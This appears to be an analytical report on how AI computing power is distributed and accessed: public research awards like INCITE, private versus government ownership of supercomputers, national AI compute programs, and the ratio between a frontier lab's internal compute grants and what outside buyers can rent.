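The US counterpart, the National AI Research Resource, began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. It combines time on public machines with cloud credits and model access donated by companies. US-based researchers and educators can apply for awards, which normally last up to a year. These awards are harder to express in H100e than INCITE's because one may consist of GPU-hours on one machine and dollars of credit on another.

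Winning an award doesn't guarantee that a team can use it. *After the Award* (2026) examined 15 programs that offer AI models or compute to academics and nonprofits. Of the ten that met its criteria, six belonged to frontier AI developers, three ran through universities or consortia, and only one was a public agency's compute program. The study describes an "authorization gap" in which a university may not approve an account for the whole group, a team may be unable to activate its credits, or the rules may forbid using the account with the data the project needs. Program statistics would still count each of these cases as access. The study worked from published terms, so it can't show how often awards go unused.

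### What an award amounts to

ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* gives the usual INCITE award as 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours on Aurora or Frontier. The value of a node-hour depends heavily on the machine. An Aurora node has six GPUs and is worth 5.1 H100e, while a Frontier node has four and is worth 0.77. The conversion is:

H100s for a year = node-hours × H100e per node ÷ 8,760

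The largest award in INCITE (2026), the program's list of projects, appears to be the one for AuroraGPT, an Argonne effort to build language models for science. It includes 3,000,000 node-hours on Aurora, or 18 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to about 1,740 H100s running for a year. It also includes 75,000 node-hours on Polaris, equivalent to another 11 H100s for a year.

The median award on Frontier was about 700,000 node-hours, or 2.8 million chip-hours. That is equivalent to only 62 H100s running for a year, even though the hour count is roughly a quarter of AuroraGPT's. The median award on Aurora was about 800,000 node-hours, equivalent to 465 H100s for a year.

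| Award | Chip-hours | H100s running for a year | Cost to rent at $2.74 per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, largest INCITE award for 2026 | 18.3 million | 1,750 | $42 million |
| Median INCITE award on Aurora | 4.8 million | 465 | $11 million |
| Median INCITE award on Frontier | 2.8 million | 62 | $1.5 million |
| EuroHPC fast lane, maximum | 50,000 | up to 6 | up to $137,000 |
| UK entry-level route, maximum | 10,000 | 1 | $27,000 |

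For 16-bit work, the Frontier award would be equivalent to twice as many H100s, or about 124. The EuroHPC figure is based on the newest machines. Some of the older ones have A100s, each equivalent to about a third of an H100.

The 2026 INCITE awards come to about 21,000 H100s for a year, divided among 75 teams. The total is roughly seven times OpenAI's average R&D compute per project at the end of 2025.

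The main advantage of these machines, which yearly averages don't show, is that a team can use thousands of chips at once. AuroraGPT's allocation would fill all of Aurora for about 12 days. One of the 2026 projects, a study of quantum materials led by Aiichiro Nakano at the University of Southern California, had already run its software on 60,000 of Aurora's GPUs, or about 51,000 H100e. That is a hundred times the largest block an ordinary customer could book online from Amazon in 2025, though the team would have had that many GPUs only briefly.

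In theory, AuroraGPT's allocation is also enough to train a fairly large language model. If Aurora's chips achieved 25% of their peak 16-bit speed, 18 million chip-hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's training compute. The project would probably get less training than that, because most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, the allocation also has to cover experiments, and the team plans a series of models from 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters.

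Few INCITE projects do anything similar. Most of the 2026 awards are for simulations of things like supernovae, fusion plasmas and subatomic particles, though many of those projects also train small models on their results. One exception is a project by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and its partners to train a language model on the health records of US veterans. The project used an earlier award to train models with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters, and now has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora to attempt one with 100 billion. The machine-learning share of INCITE may well grow, but AI researchers will have to compete for computing time with other fields, such as astronomy.

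### What academics have without an award

Most academic AI researchers work with much less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Only 50 people responded, so the exact figures may be off, but no newer count of GPUs per academic seems to be public.

A researcher with four GPUs at home gets about 35,000 chip-hours from running them all year. Renting four H100s for that long would cost about $96,000. A single fast-lane award from EuroHPC could provide more chip-hours than the researcher's own GPUs do in a year.

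More recent studies have counted the GPUs named in published papers instead of asking researchers what they have. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found that papers that used more computing power tended to have more citations and to come from countries with more research funding. They found no strong link between computing power and whether the work came from a university or a company. A likelier explanation than academics having caught up is that frontier labs publish little about their largest experiments, so their published papers look more like everyone else's.

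The evidence that more GPUs lead to better research is mixed. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading language processing conferences and found that having more GPUs did not guarantee greater influence. The study depends on what authors choose to report. It also can't count the projects that researchers never started because they had too few chips, which is probably where a shortage does the most damage.

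Access to public machines is also uneven. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time. By those figures, the average R1 user got only about 1.2 times as much time as the average user from elsewhere, so most of the imbalance comes from who gets access at all, which larger awards wouldn't change.

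### The shift to private ownership

Public institutions used to own most of the largest AI machines. In 2019, the largest was Summit, a government supercomputer at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips. By March 2025, the largest was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, had 22% of Colossus's speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured this shift with a dataset of about 500 machines. Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's combined 16-bit computing power at the start of 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the rest belonged to joint projects. The companies' share in 2025 was about 85% when computing power is measured in the fastest number format each chip supports.

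The study's growth rates roughly fit these shares. Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, estimates that the total computing power of private clusters grew 2.7× a year and that of public clusters 1.8×. The ratio of private to public capacity so grew 1.5× a year, or about 11× over the six years. If companies started with 40% of the combined total, that would give them about 88% in 2025. The dataset's figure, leaving out joint projects, is 84%, a small difference given that the growth rates are rounded.

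A bigger problem is that the dataset includes only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It covers about half of Meta's machines and none of Apple's, whereas governments usually announce theirs. Public machines are therefore probably overrepresented, which would put the true private share above 80%. In the extreme case, if the dataset included every public machine, their 15% share of the dataset would have been only 1.5% to 3% of the world's capacity.

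The exclusion of nearly all university clusters partly offsets this. To qualify, a machine must have at least 1% of the leading system's performance, which by March 2025 meant the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s. Small commercial clusters are excluded too, and there are probably many more of them, so I doubt that including everything would bring the public share anywhere near 15%.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated since the study, though ownership isn't the same as use. Epoch AI separately estimates from chip sales that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments and universities share the remaining 29% with every other company, including SpaceXAI, the neoclouds and most of China's technology industry.

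## Government-backed AI computing programs

Governments own a small part of the world's AI chips, but they subsidize or host many more. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for computing projects that governments outside the US support in their national interest. Such projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though companies seem to own most of the chips. Outside buyers therefore need to know who owns a program's hardware and who may run jobs on it, as well as the program's size, to judge how much of its computing power they could use.

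| Type of program | Who owns the chips | Who uses them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public machine | A government or public institute | Researchers who win an allocation | JUPITER, Isambard-AI |
| Subsidized access | Private clouds | Local startups, universities and agencies | IndiaAI Mission |
| Hosted campus | A company, sometimes a state-owned one | Whoever signs a long lease, often a foreign lab or cloud | Stargate UAE, much of Saudi Arabia's Humain |

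A public machine gives a state the most control, but the state has to pay for the whole machine. With subsidized access, the government pays part of a customer's bill at a private cloud, which is quick to set up but lasts only as long as the budget. On a hosted campus, the government mostly contributes land, electricity and permits, so these projects can be far larger than anything it would buy for itself.

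Canada uses all three approaches. Its December 2024 strategy set aside up to C$1 billion for public machines, C$700 million to encourage private data centers, and C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The C$300 million, roughly US$215 million, would rent about 9,000 H100s for one year at US$2.74 an hour.

### The Gulf campuses

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such deployment outside the US. It is a project of G42, an Emirati AI company, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* said the first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026. In mid-November, IT Business Net's newswire release *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power*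 (2026) still described them as "supposed to be live this year". On 23 November, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed the site as under construction.

Two hundred megawatts of IT power would run about 90,000 GB300s, or roughly 230,000 H100e. Epoch AI projects 2.02 million H100e for the full gigawatt in early 2028, more than OpenAI's fleet had at the end of 2025. Blackwell chips would provide about 1.1 to 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, so Epoch AI must be assuming a faster generation of chips.

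The other four gigawatts are much less certain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, reports that officials now want to spread the later phases across the country and put some buildings underground, according to six unnamed people. Iranian strikes in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

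Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, offers B300s to ministries and businesses through its cloud. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports a plan to expand to roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027, which would be about 40,000 H100e. Humain also has AMD's MI355X chips in service, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), but the number of chips doesn't seem to be public.

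The announced programs are much larger. HUMAIN (2025) promised up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, or about 1.5 million H100e if all of them are Blackwells. Some of those chips are planned for the United States, so the Saudi total will be smaller. The company has also discussed reaching 6.6 gigawatts by 2034.

Humain's projects between these extremes are mostly in early stages. NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) reports that 100 megawatts of a planned 360 are under development on the Red Sea coast. Humain put another 100-megawatt site, in Riyadh, out to tender only in October, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). In November, a state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).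 At Epoch AI's all-in cost of about $38 million per megawatt, that capacity would cost around $950 million, so Humain has to find most of the money elsewhere.

### India, East Asia and Europe

The IndiaAI Mission is the best-known program of subsidized access. India's cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a goal of 10,000 GPUs, and by late 2025 the government had signed up private clouds to provide about 38,000. Many are weaker than an H100, so the total was probably less than 38,000 H100e. In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000 GPUs.

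South Korea has one of the largest announced totals. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply the government and four Korean companies with more than 260,000 Blackwell chips, about 660,000 H100e. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks publicly known clusters, found about 5,000 standalone Blackwells running in the country on 1 July 2026, at Naver Cloud and SK Telecom. That is about 2% of the announced number, though the index probably misses some sites. Japan subsidizes private clouds, including SoftBank, which had 4,000 standalone Blackwells running. Japan also owns ABCI 3.0, a public machine with about 6,000 H200s.

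JUPITER is the largest of the EU's AI factories. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. None was running in 2026. If the chips were Blackwells, each site would have about ten times JUPITER's computing power. European companies already have more powerful systems than the public ones. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwells in Munich, and Mistral has 13,800 at its Bruno site in France. Mistral's are equivalent to about 35,000 H100s, compared with JUPITER's 24,000. The French government's main AI machine, Jean Zay, has about 1,500 H100s alongside older chips.

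The British government wants to expand its AI Research Resource from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops" by 2030. Isambard-AI accounts for nearly all of the 21, and its 5,448 chips reach that figure only when rated for sparse 8-bit arithmetic. On the same basis, 420 AI exaflops is about 106,000 H100e, or a seventh to an eighth of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025.

| Program | Running | Being built | Only announced |
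|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | None confirmed by 23 November 2026 | 1 gigawatt, starting with 200 megawatts | The other 4 gigawatts of the campus |
| Humain | Less than 35 megawatts of Nvidia chips, plus AMD systems | 100 megawatts at NEOM | Up to 600,000 GPUs; 6.6 gigawatts by 2034 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs signed up, late 2025 | – | 20,000 more GPUs |
| South Korea | About 5,000 Blackwells tracked | – | More than 260,000 Blackwells |
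| EU | JUPITER and other AI factories | Upgrades to the AI factories | Up to five sites of about 100,000 chips |
| UK | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | – | 420 AI exaflops by 2030 |

This gap is typical of the newest hardware. Air Street Press counted 100,000 GB200s and GB300s running worldwide in July 2026, 309,000 being installed and 1.66 million only announced, so under 5% of the total was running. Its index covers private and public projects but misses large parts of the hyperscalers' fleets.

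### Are states the largest holders outside the labs?

Governments have announced large AI computing programs, but the chips they have running don't support ranking them right after the frontier labs in compute.

The five large public supercomputers described earlier total 135,000 H100e. Adding Alps in Switzerland, Leonardo in Italy, MareNostrum 5 in Spain, Jean Zay and ABCI 3.0, based on their published chip counts, brings the total to about 160,000. A generous count would also include the company clusters in Germany, France, Japan, Korea and India that Air Street Press tracks (86,000 H100e), the whole IndiaAI pool (38,000) and the capacity Humain plans for mid-2027 (40,000), for a total of about 330,000 H100e. This leaves out China's state-funded computing centers, for which there is no good public figure.

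Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle held about 6.9 million H100e, the amount left after subtracting Google and Meta from the five hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's AI compute. Of that, 4.1 to 5.5 million would have been running. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had rented all 2.9 million of their H100e from these three companies, at least 1.2 million would have been left for everyone else.

| Holder | Compute outside the frontier labs (H100e) |
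|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | 1.2–2.6 million running |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases only | about 1 million bought |
| Meta, outside its AI lab | 0.8 million running |
| Google's own products, outside DeepMind | 0.7 million running |
| Government-backed capacity, generous count | 0.33 million, mostly running |

All but the last row are for the end of 2025, which favors governments by giving them up to 18 months of extra growth, but they still come last. Aurora, the largest state-owned machine for which there is a figure, has about 54,000 H100e. Tesla's Cortex cluster has roughly 66,000, according to Air Street Press.

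Nvidia's sales are the best evidence that government-backed programs have more compute than the count above. OpenAI's estimated 13% share of Nvidia's total sales implies that Nvidia had sold around 13.4 million H100e by the end of 2025. If two-thirds of that was sold in 2025, a 15% sovereign share would be about 1.3 million H100e in one year, four times the count above. But Nvidia decides which sales count as sovereign, and it includes all chips sold, whether or not they are running. The 15% is also a share of dollars rather than computing power. Even if the estimate is right, 1.3 million H100e spread over many countries would let only one or two governments match Meta's non-lab fleet, and companies own most of that compute.

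China's figure is the most disputed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% of the world's compute, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* works backwards from demand to estimate about 2.8 million H100e. The two estimates are compatible if smuggling brought in 1.0 to 1.8 million H100e, as Nanos and colleagues' estimate implies. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's data to put China's share at around 11%, but it measures that share in gigawatts, and the chips that Chinese companies can legally buy do less computation per watt.

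A single Chinese company can outspend most national programs. ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend $14 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. That $14 billion would buy about 470,000 H200s at $30,000 each, more than the whole government-backed total, although the purchase depended on Beijing's approval. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion a year earlier, with a focus on cloud computing and data centers. Those sums cover far more than chips, but they are still large next to the $293 million that the Saudi fund offered Humain for GPUs.

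### Tenants, licenses and power

A country is independent in computing if it can decide who uses its chips and can keep getting more of them. Most of the large programs fall short on at least one of these conditions.

Foreign tenants take much of the capacity. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. Humain has a framework agreement to provide 500 megawatts to SpaceXAI, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 1.9 gigawatts Humain wants by 2030. Nebius, a European neocloud, may take up to half of the 100 megawatts under development at NEOM. Nscale, a British neocloud, has committed 200,000 GB300s to Microsoft.

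Lenders encourage leasing to large tenants, as they do with commercial data centers. Nexithon Technologies reports that, under the Saudi fund's published criteria, customers must have signed or nearly signed for at least half of a project's capacity before the loan closes. The rule is meant to limit the lender's risk, but it also favors large tenants because a foreign lab can sign for 50 megawatts much more easily than a national university can.

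The United States controls the supply of chips, and its approvals have lagged far behind the announcements. A May 2025 agreement reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The first licenses, in October 2025, covered only American operators and left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. On 19 November, the day Humain announced its 600,000 GPUs, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. Humain's approval covered about 6% of the GPUs it had announced. Both approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Pietsch (2025), *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. The first chips under the UAE agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after the deal, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for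 UAE*.

A gigawatt of GB300s needs about 450,000 chips. Even with its full share of the quota, 100,000 chips a year, G42 would have taken about four and a half years to get that many.

The US loosened its export licensing rules for the UAE in July 2026. The Circuit's *U.S. expands UAE access to chips, satellites, military technology* (2026) reports that the UAE's government, G42 and some American companies, including OpenAI, no longer need a license. But the buyer and every end user must be on the US government's approved list for the type of export, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains. In return for access, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers.

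Electricity is the slowest part of Saudi Arabia's buildout. All data centers there were using 467 megawatts in early 2026, up from 68 in 2021, according to ministry figures in IT Business Net's release. The national target is 1.5 gigawatts by 2030, less than Humain's own goal for that year. Each new site needs a substation and a grid connection, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive. The Saudi fund also seems to treat power as the bottleneck, since it is lending Humain more for a grid connection ($373 million, sized for up to a gigawatt) than for chips. In the UAE, the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

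### What domestic researchers can book

None of the Gulf programs seems to publish the share of its capacity that local researchers can use, but the deals set upper limits.

In October 2026, Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of new Nvidia capacity, about 27,000 GPUs according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed US customer will get 50 megawatts. That leaves at most 34 megawatts, or 40%, for everyone else, including ministries, Saudi companies and other foreign customers. Humain says customers already use more than 90% of its existing cloud cluster. If a tenth of the 35 megawatts planned for mid-2027 were free, the whole country would have about 4,000 H100 equivalents available.

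The limit in the UAE is tighter. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that G42 was to get a fifth of the imported chips, and that a US official said American cloud companies would own and run the "vast majority". If OpenAI uses what G42 owns at Stargate UAE, an Emirati university may get no chips there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the site will connect every UAE government agency to the most advanced models. That would give Emirati users the models' output but no chips for their own computing.

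The South Korean government is to get about 50,000 of the 260,000 promised chips, or 19%. The rest go to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver, so Korean researchers outside those companies would have to share the government's chips with startups and government agencies.

India's smaller program is far more open to its own researchers. Indian startups, universities and agencies can apply for the whole pool, and the subsidized price averaged about 65 rupees (75 cents) per GPU-hour in 2025, compared with $2.74 on the open market in late 2026. The largest grants still go to a few national projects. Sarvam AI, a startup the government chose to build an Indian language model, got 4,096 H100s for six months, about a tenth of the pool. That is equivalent to about 2,050 H100s for a year, slightly more than AuroraGPT's INCITE award.

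## How many times larger an internal grant could be

A lab's grant and an outsider's budget become comparable once both are in H100e. The grant is a share of the lab's R&D compute, and the budget covers as many chips as it can keep on rent for a year:

ratio = (lab stock × R&D share × grant share) ÷ (outside budget ÷ (price per hour × 8,760))

OpenAI has the best-documented inputs. At the end of 2025 it had about 1.74 million H100e and used about half of them for R&D, so a grant of 1% of the research pool would be:

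1,740,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 8,700 H100e

Suppose an outsider has $10 million a year, roughly what it would cost to rent the median INCITE award on Aurora. At $2.74 an hour, the price of completed H100 rentals that EconoTimes reported in October 2026, that budget covers:

10,000,000 ÷ (2.74 × 8,760) ≈ 417 H100e

The grant is about 21 times larger. The ratio is proportional to the grant's size, so it would be about 210 for a 10% grant and 2,100 for the whole pool. Renting 8,700 H100e on the open market would cost about $209 million a year.

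Most of the gap comes from the difference in budgets. OpenAI seems to have paid about $1.70 per H100e-hour at the end of 2025, so the 1% grant would have cost it about $130 million a year, or 13 times the outsider's budget. The outsider's higher price accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6. In October 2025, a one-year H100 contract also cost about $1.70, so the ratio would have been 13.

### Grants set against what outsiders have

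The table below divides four sizes of OpenAI grant by the compute that outsiders other than the buyer with $10 million have or could get. A number below 1 means the outsider has more compute than the grant provides.

| Outside compute | H100e | 0.1% grant (870) | 1% grant (8,700) | 10% grant (87,000) | Whole pool (870,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million a year at $2.74 an hour | 417 | 2.1 | 21 | 210 | 2,100 |
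| Largest decentralized training network (Covenant-72B) | 490 | 1.8 | 18 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Largest academic award (AuroraGPT), averaged over a year | 1,750 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Well-funded startup | 3,000 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 29 | 290 |
| Whole national machine (Aurora) | 54,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Largest known rental by an outsider (ByteDance's plan in Malaysia) | 91,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
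| Uncommitted pool, end of 2025 | 170,000 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

The startup row illustrates the "few thousand" H100e that such a company could realistically rent, and would cost about $72 million a year.

No single buyer can get all the compute in the bottom three rows. Aurora serves many projects at once, and November's US rule on remote access could block ByteDance's plan. The largest signed contract is probably Jane Street's, at about 50,000 H100e, and a 10% grant would be 1.7 times larger than that. The table excludes Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, because Anthropic rents it and is a frontier lab.

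The size of the uncommitted pool is the least certain number here, with a range of 30,000 to 1 million H100e. A 10% grant would be nearly three times the size of the pool at the low end and less than a tenth of it at the high end.

The decentralized row gives the average number of machines active during one training run. All of Vast.ai, at perhaps 8,000 H100e, would be nearly as large as the 1% grant, but its machines are not in one cluster.

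### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at the values in the worked example, which gave a ratio of 21.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Resulting ratio | Section with the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's stock | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 15–26 | How much computing power the leading AI developers use |
| R&D share | 50% | 40–62% | 17–26 | How much of it goes to research and experiments |
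| Price per H100-hour | $2.74 | $1.70–5.97 | 13–45 | How GPU capacity is sold |
| Grant share | 1% | 0.002–5.5% | 0.04–115 | How research compute reaches people, projects and AI agents inside a lab |
| Outside budget | $10 million | $1 million–1 billion | 210–0.2 | How much a single outside buyer can rent |

The top of the range for the R&D share comes from OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, and VKTR puts OpenAI's total payments to Microsoft that year at about $17.2 billion. The first figure is 62% of the second, and using that share would raise the research pool to about 1.07 million H100e. However, the payments may cover more than computing, and they leave out what OpenAI paid Oracle and CoreWeave.

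The accounts give another reason to think that half is too low. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024, $5 billion, was 64% of the $7.81 billion that OpenAI recorded as R&D expense in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The 2025 estimate, $8 billion, was only 42% of that year's $19.18 billion. Either other costs, such as pay, grew much faster than compute, or OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on R&D compute. However, Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, which would leave 48% of the reported $16.3 billion compute bill for research. Half still seems a fair central value, but the true share looks more likely to be above half than below it.

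Prices vary widely because outsiders buy in very different ways. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rates from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon's prepaid Capacity Blocks cost $5.97 an hour. At that price, the largest block a customer could book online in 2025, 512 H100s for 182 days, would cost $13.4 million, more than twice the $6.1 million it would cost at the market price. For someone who needs one connected cluster and can't negotiate a contract, the ratio may therefore be closer to 45 than to 21.

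If errors in the stock, the R&D share and the price are independent, they partly offset each other. A standard way to combine them is to turn each into a factor, take logarithms, and add the squares:

combined factor = exp(√(ln² a + ln² b + ln² c))

On the low side, the factors are 1.39 for the stock, 1.25 for the share and 1.61 for the price, which combine to 1.86. The low end of the ratio is therefore 21 ÷ 1.86, or about 11. The same calculation on the high side gives about 48. The range would be 7 to 71 if every input were at its extreme at once, but that is very unlikely.

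So for a 1% grant and a $10 million budget, the ratio is uncertain by about a factor of two either way. The grant share and the budget affect it far more, and better measurement of fleets and prices wouldn't narrow their range, because a lab chooses the share and a buyer chooses the budget. The lowest grant share in the table corresponds to 16 H100e, the low estimate of agent inference for a heavy user at OpenAI. The highest is 3,000 times as large and corresponds to 48,000 H100e, the upper estimate for one of the company's main research bets.

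It can be more useful to ask what budget would match a given grant:

matching budget = grant in H100e × price per hour × 8,760

At $2.74 per H100e-hour, the average R&D compute per OpenAI researcher at the end of 2025 (1,700 H100e) would cost an outsider about $41 million a year. The average per project (2,900 H100e) would cost $70 million a year, and a main bet (29,000 to 48,000 H100e) would cost $0.7 billion to $1.2 billion a year.

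### An extrapolation to late 2026

The worked example understates the current ratio because it combines a year-old estimate of OpenAI's fleet with a recent price. No newer estimate is available, and the figures here are extrapolated.

One way to estimate the future size of OpenAI's fleet is from its power capacity. Epoch AI wrote in May that some outside analysts expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 a year earlier. If the additional 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts all went to Blackwell chips, at 1,210 H100e per megawatt, the fleet would reach 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e.

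An estimate based on OpenAI's accounts is lower. OpenAI's adjusted costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter. If 60% to 70% of that went to compute, its annual rate of compute spending was $50 billion to $59 billion. At $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for 2.3 to 4.5 million H100e. Part of the difference is timing, because the accounts cover the summer and the power forecasts are for December. The accounts also record actual spending, while the forecasts depend on new sites opening on schedule. Four million H100e is a reasonable middle figure.

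If half of the fleet went to R&D, as in 2025, a 1% grant would be 20,000 H100e, about 48 times what a $10 million purchase would provide. The R&D share may have risen since then. Sacra reports a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's inference costs in 2026, which would leave 72% of the planned $50 billion for R&D and raise the ratio to 69. But that projection may cover only part of the inference and leave out free users, for example. The lowest fleet estimate with a 50% share gives a ratio of 28, and the highest with a 72% share gives 116.

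Anthropic's figures involve less guesswork because the company has reported its spending. In the third quarter of 2026, its R&D compute may have cost up to $27 billion at an annual rate, enough for 1.2 to 2.1 million H100e at the same prices. A grant of 1% of that compute would be 30 to 49 times what $10 million rents.

OpenAI's central figure of 48 is 3.7 times the ratio of 13 in October 2025, when the same budget rented about 670 H100e. The larger fleet accounts for a factor of 2.3 and the higher rental price for a factor of 1.6. Because of the price increase, an outsider with the same budget could rent nearly 40% less computing power than a year earlier.

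### Where money stops being the limit

Most outsiders are limited by money. Four hundred H100s were hard to find in the spring of 2026, but a buyer with $10 million could normally get them. For some larger purchases, the limit is the supply of chips. Perhaps 8,500 H100e of the uncommitted pool were free at the end of 2025, and renting all of them for a year would cost about $204 million, almost exactly the price of the 1% grant. A buyer with more money than that would have had to wait for new sites or persuade an owner to give up chips it was using. The estimate of the pool's size has such a wide range that supply could become the limit anywhere from $36 million to $1.2 billion a year.

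But buyers with billions of dollars do find chips. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has agreed to rent capacity to Reflection AI, a startup that develops AI models, for $150 million a month. The number of chips isn't public, but it can be estimated from the price of a larger SpaceX deal. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That works out to $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Reflection would get about 46,000 H100e, and at $2.74 it would get 75,000. That is 5% to 9% of OpenAI's research pool at the end of 2025, and at least as much as most of OpenAI's main bets could have had.

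A startup with $1.8 billion a year can therefore match nearly any single internal grant, though not the lab as a whole. This is a good argument that money, more than privileged access to chips, separates most outsiders from the labs. It also fits Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, which concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on a frontier lab's growth. A lab can raise tens of billions of dollars and then has to find chips and power, while a university department runs out of money long before it runs out of suppliers.

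Large purchases are worse value, however, because compute is scarce. Google's $4.50 is 64% above October's market price for an H100-hour, although newer chips offer more memory for the money. An order for 87,000 H100e, the size of the 10% grant, would take half of the uncommitted pool and, by the rough formula for price impact, raise prices by 50% to 100%. That would increase the bill from $2.1 billion a year to between $3.2 billion and $4.2 billion. The formula becomes unreliable for an order that big, but prices would clearly rise. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year and still not meet demand.

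A lab makes an internal grant by moving chips it already has, as OpenAI did within a week in August 2026, and other teams then can't run the experiments they would have used those chips for. An outsider who wants tens of thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract first, and the best sites may have no room for months.

### Time limits and control

The formula gives both sides their chips for a full year, which flatters the grant. OpenAI's leaders re-rank projects every one to two months, and a project can lose its compute at any review. For a temporary grant, the ratio of chip-hours is:

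annual ratio × months of the grant ÷ 12

A 1% grant that lasts two months provides 12.7 million chip-hours, worth about $35 million at market prices, so it is only 3.5 times the outsider's annual budget. The outsider could also spend its $10 million in two months and rent 2,500 H100s, compared with the grant's 8,700. A lab can renew a grant, and a successful project probably gets more compute at the next review. But a renter with a fixed contract knows in advance how long its chips will be available. Even very large customers don't always have that security, since SpaceX can take back Colossus 1 with 90 days' notice.

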